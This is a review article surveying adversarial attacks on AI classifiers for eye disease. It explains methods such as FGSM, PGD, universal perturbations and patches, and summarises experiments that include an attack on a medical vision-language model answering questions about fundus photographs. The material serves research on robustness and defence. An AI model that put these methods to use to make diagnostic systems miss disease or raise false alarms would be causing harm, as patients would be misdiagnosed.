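# Adversarial robustness of AI classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, macular degeneration, glaucoma and cataract

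## Eye disease classifiers and adversarial perturbations

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody has deliberately altered its input. In laboratory experiments, programs that grade photographs and scans of the eye have classified diseased eyes as healthy, or healthy eyes as diseased, after changes to the image too small for a doctor to notice. These programs also make mistakes on unaltered images because of blur, poor exposure or an unfamiliar camera.

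Some eye disease classifiers already decide which patients go to a specialist. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared IDx-DR, the first device to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Its main trial had 900 participants, and according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, it detected more than mild disease in 87.2% of the people who had it and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of the others. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) reviewed the attacks on eye classifiers and concluded that nobody had yet developed attack algorithms for the particular kinds of eye image.

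### The diseases and the images

The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Blindness and vision impairment* (2023) lists all four diseases among the leading causes of vision loss. It reports that about a billion people have vision impairment that was preventable or is still untreated. Of these, 94 million have lost distance vision to cataract, 8 million to age-related macular degeneration, 7.7 million to glaucoma and 3.9 million to diabetic retinopathy.

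Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its signs are small, and the review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* lists microaneurysms (dot-like bulges in the vessel walls), haemorrhages and exudates (deposits from leaking vessels). The usual image is a fundus photograph, a colour photograph of the back of the eye that shows the retina, its vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Doctors grade the disease as 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative). They also look for macular oedema, swelling at the centre of the retina.

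Age-related macular degeneration damages the macula, the central area of the retina that people need for reading and recognising faces. Early on, it shows as drusen, pale deposits under the retina. Later, abnormal new vessels may leak fluid and blood, or patches of tissue may die. Drusen are visible in a fundus photograph, but fluid is much easier to find with optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve. It appears in a fundus photograph as an enlarged cup, the pale hollow in the middle of the optic disc, and in an OCT scan as a thinning layer of nerve fibres.

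Cataract differs from the other three diseases because it clouds the lens at the front of the eye and does not affect the retina. Doctors usually examine it with a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow, bright beam, and a slit-lamp photograph shows the clouding directly. A fundus camera shoots through the lens, so in a fundus photograph a cataract appears only as blur. *Machine Learning for Cataract Classification/Grading on Ophthalmic Imaging Modalities* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes a scale based entirely on this blur. At grade 0 the photograph is clear, at grade 1 the small vessels are blurred, at grade 2 the larger vessels are, at grade 3 the optic disc is, and at grade 4 the whole image is obscured. A fundus photograph cannot show where in the lens the clouding is, which is how doctors tell the types of cataract apart.

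A cataract classifier has to measure the blur that a retinopathy classifier should ignore. This blur is easy to detect. The best network in *Explainable Deep Learning for Cataract Detection in Retinal Images* (Abbaszadeh Bavil Soflaei and SamadZamini, 2025) reached 98.58% accuracy, although the data held 2,873 normal photographs and only 293 with cataract, so labelling every photograph normal would have been about 91% accurate. But a badly focused camera produces much the same picture as a cloudy lens.

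Most of the attack experiments draw on a handful of public datasets:

- **EyePACS/Kaggle.** EyePACS is an American retinopathy screening network. It supplied 88,702 fundus photographs, graded 0 to 4, for a contest on the website Kaggle, and many studies use only the 35,126 in the training part.
- **APTOS.** A 2019 Kaggle contest of the Asia Pacific Tele-Ophthalmology Society released about 3,700 graded fundus photographs from India.
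- **Messidor.** These are fundus photographs from French hospitals. The extended version, Messidor-2, has 1,748 images from 874 patients.
- **Kermany OCT.** Named after the first author of a 2018 paper, this set has more than 80,000 OCT scans in four classes: abnormal new vessels, diabetic macular oedema, drusen and normal.

### From image to referral

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, often 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. A neural network turns those numbers into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, set the pattern that most later work follows. They trained on 128,175 fundus photographs, each graded three to seven times by a panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. Training starts with random parameters, compares the network's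 output for each photograph with the doctors' grade, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The system averaged the outputs of ten such networks to give a score between 0 and 1 for referable diabetic retinopathy, which they defined as moderate or worse retinopathy, referable macular oedema, or both.

Sensitivity is the share of eyes with referable disease that the system flags, and specificity is the share of eyes without it that the system passes. Moving the threshold raises one and lowers the other. Gulshan and colleagues reported results for the same networks at two thresholds. One of their test sets had 8,788 photographs that doctors judged good enough to grade, and 683 of them showed referable disease. On these photographs, the high-sensitivity threshold gave a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4%, or about 17 missed cases and 535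 false alarms. The high-specificity threshold gave 90.3% and 98.1%, or about 66 missed cases and 154 false alarms.

Choosing a different threshold cannot fix a classifier whose scores separate diseased and healthy eyes poorly. Jena and Rayguru (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, trained three rather poor networks on the Kaggle photographs, counted even mild retinopathy as disease, and set each threshold on separate calibration images to catch 95% of cases. One standard network then flagged 3,321 of the 3,904 healthy test images. When disease is rare, even a decent system mostly flags healthy people. Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, followed 1,051 patients at an Italian hospital, of whom 25 had referable disease. The software flagged all 25, along with 246 others, so about one flagged patient in eleven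 needed the referral. The manufacturer fixes the threshold, and the clinic sees only "suspected" or "not suspected", not the score.

For macular degeneration, the meta-analysis *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* reports pooled sensitivity and specificity above 0.90 on fundus photographs, with thresholds that a clinic can adjust.

An attacker only has to move the classifier's score across the decision threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, an image that scores 0.45 needs a much smaller perturbation than one that scores 0.05. A clinic that lowers its threshold to catch more disease therefore makes it harder for an attacker to get a diseased eye classified as healthy, but easier to get a healthy eye classified as diseased.

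### Adversarial examples and kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an image that somebody has changed on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong, usually while people see the same content. The change is called a perturbation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, formally define an adversarial example as an image that the classifier labels incorrectly, even though people can hardly tell it from a clean image that the classifier labels correctly.

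Researchers usually limit how noticeable a perturbation can be by setting ε, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers often give ε in steps out of 255. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their tests to 16 steps or fewer, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they see them at all. Comparing ε across papers requires knowing the scale each one uses. One step is about 0.004 if values run from 0 to 1, but it was 0.007 in the best-known demonstration, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), because the network rescales its input.

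ε is only one way to measure a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out three: the largest change to any value (L∞, which ε limits), the number of altered pixels (L0) and the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images (L2). They add that none of them matches human perception perfectly. That caveat carries extra weight for retinas, where a microaneurysm covers a few pixels and a doctor cares a great deal about those pixels.

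In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong answer in advance, such as "grade 0" for an eye with grade 4 disease, while in an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski give the example of a photograph of the front of the eye that shows a cataract, which the attacker alters until the classifier calls it healthy. The distinction disappears when there are only two classes, since only one answer is wrong. It matters a lot with five grades, because an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the predicted grade from 3 to 4, which doesn't affect the referral.

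Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how its output responds to each pixel. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks this access and instead computes the change on a substitute model, which often works on the real one too. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, ran both kinds against a retinopathy classifier. They trained their substitute independently but gave it the same architecture as the target. This assumes a fairly well-informed outsider, although they point out that most medical classifiers start from the same few published networks.

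Most attacks compute a new change for every image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors on many images, so the attacker computes it once and then only has to add it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns by going through a set of everyday photographs of animals and objects one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a photograph's label, they added the smallest extra change that did, then shrank the total back within a set limit. With a limit of 10 steps out of 255, one pattern changed the label of 93.7% of new photographs of the same kind for one network. Patterns computed on the network VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels for every other network they tried. These figures count all changed labels, including any that were wrong to begin with, so they are not exactly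 error rates.

### How the standard attacks work

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label and θ is the model's parameters. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises, and the sign function keeps only the direction. The attack therefore changes every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, and it requires only one gradient calculation. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

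Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each round is:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is normally smaller than ε. The projection Π puts back inside the limit any value that has strayed too far from the original. Say a pixel starts at 100 and ε is 2. It can move anywhere between 98 and 102, and if a step would take it to 103, the projection returns it to 102. Because the gradient is new at every step, the attack can change course as the model's response changes. (Finlayson and colleagues print the formula with ε in the place of α, which can confuse anyone trying to reproduce it. They ran 20 rounds with a limit of 0.02.)

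Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which the manual *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes as PGD without a random starting point. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the chosen label, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. It does this by minimising that size plus a penalty for not having reached the label.

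Repeating the step makes the attack stronger. On 50,000 everyday photographs, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM roughly halved a network's accuracy at the smallest limit they tried, 2 steps out of 255, and then did little more damage until the limit reached 32. BIM did more harm at every limit below 48, with finer changes. Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck in poor solutions by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD has become the standard test largely because of this conjecture, but the evidence came from handwritten digits and very small photographs. Some other attack may still break a model that withstands PGD, and the model's true robustness can only be equal to or lower than what any one attack measures.

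### A linear example

A made-up classifier shows why a change of one step in 255 can matter. It multiplies each value in the image by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, then converts the score to a probability of disease with the formula 1/(1 + e^−score). The image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 1/255, the smallest change that the file can store.

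The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change adds a tiny amount to the score, and all of them add in the same direction:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Now choose the directions by coin toss. The changes are exactly as large, but they mostly cancel, and what remains grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

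A random change of one standard deviation leaves an eye with a score of −3 at about a 5% probability of disease. Aligned changes raise the score to 2.9, a probability of 95%. Changing just over half of the pixel values in this way is enough to pass 50%. Random noise would have to shift the score by almost 200 standard deviations to do the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this calculation. For an input with n values and weights of average size m, a perturbation aligned with the weights moves the score by ε × m × n, so the same ε can move the score further in larger images. A test on a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s supports their account. FGSM raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though with a far larger ε of 0.25.

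The example leaves out several complications. Real weights differ in size. A pixel value that is already 0, as in the wide black border of a fundus photograph, cannot go lower. Clinics also take much larger photographs and shrink them before classification, which may average away part of a change made to the original file.

The linear argument's biggest omission is that neural networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the argument to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing where a network's response bends along a line from the original image. It found more bending in the FGSM direction than in a random one, the opposite of what the linear argument requires. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that ran partly against the gradient at the original image. The linear argument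 explains how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output, and why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, but it does not settle why a particular eye classifier fails.

### Worst case and average case

The gap between 5.9 and 0.015 also reflects two meanings of "robust". One is average performance on poor images, measured by counting how many photographs with ordinary blur, noise or bad lighting the classifier gets right. The other is worst-case performance, which Mądry and colleagues define by taking, for each image, the allowed change that does the most damage, and then averaging over images. A classifier that is right on 95 out of 100 slightly altered versions of the same photograph does well on average but fails in the worst case, because an attacker needs only one of the other five.

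Training with random noise does little to protect a network from adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digit images with random changes of size ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

Researchers disagree about how closely adversarial robustness is related to robustness against everyday faults such as blur. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) treats adversarial changes as a worst-case analysis, separate from everyday faults. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that they are closely related, at least for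 some everyday changes such as random noise. These positions are closer than they sound, since the answer seems to depend on which fault one tests. This is a good reason to measure both properties rather than infer one from the other.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images with their correct labels, can make the network considerably worse at handling ordinary image faults, especially fog and changes in contrast. Earlier work on small photographs had found an improvement, and none of these experiments used eye images. The result is still relevant to eye images because cataracts cause roughly this kind of haze and loss of contrast in fundus photographs, and many of the older patients who come for retinopathy screening have cataracts.

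## Attack experiments on diabetic retinopathy classifiers

Zbrzezny and Grzybowski begin their history of attacks on eye classifiers in April 2018, the month the FDA cleared IDx-DR. They start with *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images by deep learning based retinal image analysis algorithms* (Shah, Lynch and colleagues, 2018). Three of the paper's nine authors worked for IDx, the company that made IDx-DR.

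### Experiments from 2018 to 2020

Shah and colleagues compared two designs of retinopathy software. An image-based network diagnoses from the whole photograph, with no intermediate step that a doctor could check. A hybrid lesion-based system first runs separate detectors for different lesions, then uses their outputs to make the diagnosis.

According to Zbrzezny and Grzybowski's review, Shah and colleagues used the hybrid and two image-based networks, CNN-0 and CNN-1, which followed the published designs AlexNet and ENet. They computed adversarial versions of EyePACS photographs on CNN-0 with the basic iterative method, then tested them on CNN-1 and the hybrid. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski report that accuracy fell by 45% for the image-based network and 0.6% for the hybrid. In the abstract of the original paper, Shah and colleagues give no figures and say only that image-based networks are "significantly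 more susceptible". They do specify that the attacked photographs all showed referable retinopathy, so the experiment measured missed disease, not false alarms.

The gap between CNN-1's 45% loss and the hybrid's 0.6% loss is large, but the attack was much better suited to CNN-1. Both models faced a transfer attack, using perturbations made for CNN-0. CNN-1 resembles CNN-0, since both learned to map a whole photograph to a diagnosis, and perturbations often transfer between similar networks. The hybrid works quite differently. Its 0.6% loss shows that a perturbation aimed at another model had little effect on it, which is a much weaker property than resistance to an attack aimed at the hybrid itself.

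As the review describes it, the experiment did not include a direct attack on the hybrid, though one looks feasible. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, the report of the IDx-DR trial, describes a product of the same general design. Most of its lesion detectors are neural networks, the microaneurysm detector uses a bank of filters, and a separately trained algorithm combines the outputs. An attacker can follow the gradients of the neural networks and train a substitute for any part that lacks gradients. The design might still help, because hiding a badly diseased eye could mean suppressing several detectors at once, but only a direct attack would show whether it does.

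The authors' interest in the outcome is another reason to want one. Five of the nine, including all three IDx employees, had co-written the 2016 paper that described the hybrid. Their interest doesn't make the result wrong, but the hybrid got the easier test.

Finlayson and colleagues published a more thorough experiment the same year. They merged the training and test photographs from the Kaggle contest, relabelled them as referable or not, and split them again so that no patient appeared in both sets. They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network pretrained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet. It reached an accuracy of 91.0% and an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.910. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

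A white-box PGD attack with ε = 0.02 reduced accuracy to 0% and the AUC to 0.000, and the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%. An AUC of zero is below chance and means that every diseased eye scored lower than every healthy one. The ranking was reversed because the attack used the correct label for each photograph to push its score the other way. A real attacker would more likely push scores in one direction, for instance to get healthy eyes referred.

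The transfer attack was almost as effective, reducing accuracy to 0.01%. In the same paper, transfer attacks reduced accuracy to 15.1% on the chest X-ray classifier and 37.9% on the skin classifier, so the retinopathy classifier was the easiest of the three to attack without access to the target model. However, this result relied on a substitute model with the same architecture as the target.

Finlayson and colleagues also tried visible patches. They optimised a single pattern over the whole training set while varying its position, angle and size, so that it would work on any photograph. The patch cut accuracy on the test images to 0.3%, or to 3.9% when they computed it on the substitute model. As a control, they pasted on ordinary photographs that the classifier had placed most confidently in the desired class. This lowered accuracy by only 12.5 percentage points, to 78.5%, so most of the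 patch's effect came from the optimised pattern rather than from covering part of the retina with a convincing image. Any doctor would notice the patch, but the attack matters for systems that issue a result without anyone looking at the photograph.

Yoo and Choi (2020), in *Outcomes of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models for Ophthalmology Imaging Domains*, asked whether the type of image affects the outcome of an attack. They trained two-class networks for diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular oedema on ordinary fundus photographs, OCT scans, and ultra-widefield photographs, which capture much more of the retina in one shot. They generated adversarial images using the InceptionV3 network and a single FGSM step with ε = 0.010, then tested the same images on MobileNetV2 and ResNet50.

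| Accuracy in Yoo and Choi | InceptionV3, clean | InceptionV3, white-box | MobileNetV2, transfer | ResNet50, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus photographs | 89.1% | 13.4% | 63.7% | 77.5% |
| Ultra-widefield photographs | 97.6% | 5.0% | 74.3% | 72.1% |
| OCT scans | 99.6% | 8.2% | 68.8% | 64.8% |

The white-box attack sharply reduced the accuracy of all three classifiers, and the two with the highest clean accuracy had the lowest accuracy under attack. The adversarial images had far less effect when transferred to the other two networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50. If those networks were initially about as accurate as InceptionV3, they lost between 12 and 35 percentage points. No image type was consistently safer from transfer. Of the three types, adversarial fundus photographs transferred best to MobileNetV2 but worst to ResNet50.

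Finlayson and colleagues' transfer attack reduced accuracy to 0.01%, while Yoo and Choi's reduced it to 77.5%. Both attacks used the same kind of photograph and targeted a network of the same name. Finlayson and colleagues used 20 rounds, a nominally larger ε and a substitute network with the target's own architecture. Yoo and Choi used one round, a smaller ε and a substitute with a different architecture. Because the attacks differed in all three ways, the results don't show how much each difference contributed, and neither figure can be taken as typical of what an outsider would achieve.

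Zbrzezny and Grzybowski summarize Yoo and Choi's results by saying that FGSM attacks help "deep learning models perform better". In Yoo and Choi's results, the attacks made the models perform worse, and the remark may be a garbled reference to adversarial training. The error is small, but the same review is also the source of the 45% and 0.6% figures for Shah's experiment.

Much of the later work assumed that undefended retinopathy classifiers fail under attack and went on to other questions. *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading* (2020) changed the exposure of the photograph. *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion*, by Lal and colleagues, paired an attack that adds speckle noise with a defence. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) used attacks to assess diagnostic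 networks. Other researchers computed universal perturbations for retinopathy images.

### Image tokenizers

Some newer medical systems contain an image tokenizer, which the classifiers of 2018 lacked. It turns an image into a short sequence of codes, much as a language model splits text into tokens. An encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, and a quantizer then replaces each list with a code from a limited set. Software can rebuild an image from the codes and classify that image, classify the codes directly, or pass them to a language model that answers questions about the original image.

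In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026), Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues attacked four tokenizers on chest X-rays, skin images and APTOS fundus photographs. For retinopathy, they used 256 photographs, half of them with referable disease (grades 2 to 4), and ran each attack for 50 rounds.

They first attacked the ordinary classifiers without a tokenizer. The AUC fell to 0.00 on all three kinds of image at every perturbation limit they tried, so white-box attacks on undefended classifiers work as well in 2026 as they did in 2018. The smallest limit, 0.5/255, is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store, so that result applies only to an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the model.

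Their second attack used the correct diagnosis and the gradients of the whole chain from encoder to classifier. At ε = 2/255, the AUC for rebuilt images averaged 0.005 with one tokenizer and 0.000 with the other three. A classifier that took the codes directly as input still had an average AUC of 0.74 to 0.78 on the same attacked images.

The third attack needs neither the diagnosis nor the classifier, only the tokenizer's weights, which are public. The quantizer assigns a new code whenever the encoder's numbers cross a boundary, and the attack pushes them towards the nearest boundary and then as far beyond it as the limit allows. This time the classifiers that read the codes directly suffered most. These are the AUCs on the APTOS photographs:

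| Tokenizer in Loughzali and colleagues | Codes, clean | Codes, ε = 1/255 | Codes, ε = 2/255 | Codes, ε = 8/255 | Rebuilt image, clean | Rebuilt image, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | 0.951 | 0.926 | 0.879 | 0.734 | 0.997 | 0.926 |
| FSQ | 0.954 | 0.891 | 0.730 | 0.491 | 0.932 | 0.883 |
| UniTok | 0.980 | 0.914 | 0.791 | 0.398 | 0.993 | 0.939 |
| MedITok | 0.987 | 0.570 | 0.134 | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.880 |

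MedITok, the only one of the four built for medical images, performed best on clean photographs but was by far the easiest to attack. UniTok, which has the same architecture but was trained on general images, was much harder to attack. Medical training evidently gave no protection here, but the comparison can't show that it caused the weakness, because the two may differ in other details of their training.

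MedITok's AUC of 0.038 is also odd, since the attack did not use the labels. Moving each photograph away from its original position was apparently enough to make diseased eyes look healthy and vice versa.

As a control, Loughzali and colleagues ran the same attack but stopped rewarding it once a code had changed. Both versions changed about 99% of MedITok's codes at ε = 2/255, but the AUC, averaged over the three kinds of image, was 0.868 with the control and 0.239 with the original attack. The harm came from how far the attack pushed past the point where a code changes, so counting changed codes is a poor way to judge an attack.

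The size of these perturbations is uncertain. The main text measures ε on a scale from −1 to 1, where 2/255 equals one step in pixel value. The appendix gives the same results in what it calls the pixel convention, where 2/255 would be two steps. Either change is too small for a person to see, but the difference matters when comparing the tokenizers with other models.

### Vision-language models

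Loughzali and colleagues then tried the third attack on a version of LLaVA-Med, a model that answers written questions about medical images, that uses MedITok to encode the images. The attack had no access to the question, the answer or the language model. They used 20 APTOS photographs, ten with referable retinopathy and ten without. Before the attack, the model answered the retinopathy question correctly for all ten photographs with referable retinopathy and seven of the ten without.

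At a perturbation size of ε = 2/255, the model classified four of the ten diseased eyes as healthy and six of the seven healthy eyes as diseased. At 8/255, it missed three of the diseased eyes and diagnosed disease in all seven healthy ones. In one case it described proliferative retinopathy in a normal retina. Random noise of the same size did not reduce accuracy, and the model gave 18 correct answers out of 20.

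Under attack, the model classified 5 of the 20 photographs correctly at a limit of 4/255, its lowest score, and 8 at the larger limit of 8/255. The score rose even though the attack was no weaker. The counts imply that at 8/255 the model labelled about 16 of the 20 photographs as diseased, so it was right about most of the diseased eyes.

The model was also asked which part of the body each photograph showed. It answered correctly for all 20 clean images, 13 at ε = 2/255 and none at 4/255 or above. It described one retina as an abdomen with a visible liver. The attack would poorly suit someone who wants a believable wrong diagnosis, because the attacker can't control the direction of the error. Asking the model about the body part would also expose the attack at 4/255 or above, though it would miss most cases at 2/255. These results come from only 20 photographs and one model.

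*SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports a similar weakness in other medical vision-language models. Models with ordinary medical training did well on clean images, but their overall accuracy fell to roughly 25–26% under a PGD attack. That figure is an average over several types of medical image and is not specific to retinopathy.

### A transferability study with untrained classifiers

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, ran seven attacks on seven networks at five limits, with four sets of medical images, for 3,500 combinations in all. One set, RetinaMNIST, covers diabetic retinopathy. The paper lists it as greyscale OCT, but it consists of colour fundus photographs with the five retinopathy grades.

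Curl and colleagues report high attack success rates, but on networks that had never learned to grade retinopathy. The networks had been trained on ImageNet and were not trained further on the medical images. Attacks transferred between vision transformers, a newer type of network that relates distant parts of an image to one another, with more than 91% success. Between the older convolutional networks, the average success rate was 75.5% to 79.0%, depending on the limit.

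The paper also defines success as the share of perturbed images that a network gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway. A network that picked one of five grades at random would give an attacker a success rate of about 80% with no perturbation. This probably explains the study's main finding, that success hardly depends on the size of the perturbation, since errors that were there from the start count at any size. Raising the limit from 2/255 to 32/255 added only about 3.5 percentage points to the success rate of attacks transferred between convolutional networks.

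Curl and colleagues rightly argue that researchers should report more than a success rate, but their own rates are not evidence of how easily attacks transfer between working retinopathy classifiers.

### Retinal foundation models

A foundation model learns general features from a very large collection of images, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks with far fewer labelled examples. *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces* (2026) describes four such models for the retina. RETFound learned by filling in hidden parts of 904,170 fundus photographs from hospitals. PRETI did the same with just over a million photographs and also used the patient's age and sex. FLAIR learned to match 288,307 public photographs with written descriptions of disease, and URFound combined fundus photographs, OCT scans and text.

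Searches of preprints found no adversarial attack on RETFound, although they could have missed a journal article. Neither of the 2026 attack studies includes any of these four models. This is a serious gap because many developers may build on the same few models.

The closest evidence for RETFound comes from an experiment without an attacker. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) reports that altering the background of fundus photographs, while preserving the vessels, the area next to them and the optic disc, reduced RETFound's performance. Using software to find lesions and paint over them changed its predictions little. The software may have missed some lesions, so this does not prove that RETFound ignores them. The results do suggest that the model responds to features such as lighting, pigmentation and texture, which an attacker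 could change without altering any lesions.

MedITok's failure suggests a possible attack. If developers build many classifiers on one public encoder, an attacker can study the encoder and compute perturbations that disrupt all the classifiers without seeing any of them. Whether this would work on RETFound is an open question, and the four tokenizers' results under the same attack varied too widely to predict how another model would respond.

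### Why success rates from different studies cannot be ranked

The percentages reported in these experiments can't be used to rank the attacks or the networks. One reason is that they are calculated in different ways. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right, and an attack turns 450 of those 900 into errors while the other 100 stay wrong, the attack success rate is 50% counting only the photographs that were right before. It is 55% counting every error afterwards, as Curl and colleagues do. Accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, which is an absolute drop of 45 percentage points and a relative drop of 50%. The "45% reduction" in the review of Shah's experiment could be either an absolute or a relative drop.

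The mix of patients affects the results even more. In Vassallo and colleagues' Italian clinic, 25 of 1,051 patients had referable disease. An attack that hid all 25 cases would lower a perfect classifier's accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, while one that made every healthy patient look diseased would lower it by 97.6 points. Loughzali and colleagues used equal numbers of diseased and healthy eyes, and Shah and colleagues attacked only diseased ones, so they would have got different figures even with identical software.

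The studies also divide the grades of retinopathy differently. Finlayson and colleagues and Loughzali and colleagues separated grades 2 to 4 from the rest, which groups mild cases with healthy eyes. *Medical Aegis* (2021), a study of ways to detect attacked images, counted any retinopathy as disease, including mild cases. An attack that makes a mild case look healthy therefore succeeds under the *Medical Aegis* definition but does not change the classification under the other.

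Perturbation limits and attacks vary just as much. Finlayson and colleagues give ε as 0.02 without stating the scale. This would be about five steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and half that if they run from −1 to 1. Yoo and Choi also give their ε of 0.010 without a scale. *Multiple instance learning based classification of diabetic retinopathy in weakly-labeled widefield OCTA*, which applied FGSM to scans of the retina's blood vessels, used 0.1. The paper's reason for using FGSM is that contrast and brightness vary between scans, but FGSM alters pixels in the most damaging direction, so it imitates that variation poorly. A network that does well against a single FGSM step may also fail against 20 or 50 rounds of PGD.

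Comparisons within one study are much safer, because the images, the limit and the way of counting stay the same. Finlayson and colleagues' ordinary and optimised patches can be compared fairly, as can Loughzali and colleagues' two versions of the tokenizer attack. The comparison between Shah and colleagues' two designs is nearly as fair, but the attack images came from a network much more like one design than the other.

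## Attack experiments on macular disease, glaucoma and cataract classifiers

Researchers have studied attacks on classifiers for macular degeneration, glaucoma and cataract much less than attacks on retinopathy classifiers. The main experiments on macular disease all use the same public set of OCT scans, the work on glaucoma is scattered, and the useful evidence for cataract is indirect.

### Macular disease in OCT scans

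Only two of the four classes in the Kermany OCT dataset concern macular degeneration. Drusen are a sign of the early disease. Choroidal neovascularisation (CNV), the growth of abnormal new vessels from the layer beneath the retina, usually indicates the late "wet" form, although severe short-sightedness can also cause it. The other two classes are diabetic macular oedema and normal. The dataset has no class for the other late form of macular degeneration, in which patches of tissue die.

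Accuracy alone doesn't measure how serious each error is. If a classifier mistakes CNV for diabetic oedema, the patient still reaches a specialist. If it mistakes CNV for drusen, the patient may wait months for urgent treatment, and if it classifies the scan as normal, the patient may not be referred at all.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, computed universal perturbations for seven networks. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on 7,840 scans and tested them on 3,360 others, with equal numbers in each class. Average accuracy on unperturbed scans was 95.8%. They built each perturbation much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had, but used an FGSM step for each scan, which also let them target a chosen class.

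Hirano and colleagues limited the magnitude of each pattern to 6% of that of an average scan. This allows a change of about 15 brightness levels out of 255 when magnitude is measured by the largest change to any pixel, and a typical change of about 3 levels per pixel when it is measured by straight-line distance. They describe both versions as almost imperceptible.

The 15-step patterns changed the predicted label of 72% to 75% of test scans on every network, while random patterns of the same size changed at most 5.4%. The rate would be near 75% if a network gave every scan the same label, because a quarter of the scans had that label already. The networks came close to this. Under attack, Inception V3 labelled most scans as CNV, and ResNet50, attacked with the straight-line version, labelled most as diabetic oedema. In a clinic, either attack would produce many false alarms but few missed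 cases.

Hirano and colleagues then tried to force a particular answer, using the straight-line limit. Their success rates count every scan classified as the target class, including the quarter that actually belonged to it. The last column below corrects for this by estimating the share of diseased scans labelled normal after the attack, assuming the normal scans were still labelled normal.

| Network | All scans labelled CNV | All scans labelled normal | Diseased scans labelled normal (estimate) |
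|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 95.9% | 84.1% | 79% |
| ResNet50 | 98.5% | 84.9% | 80% |
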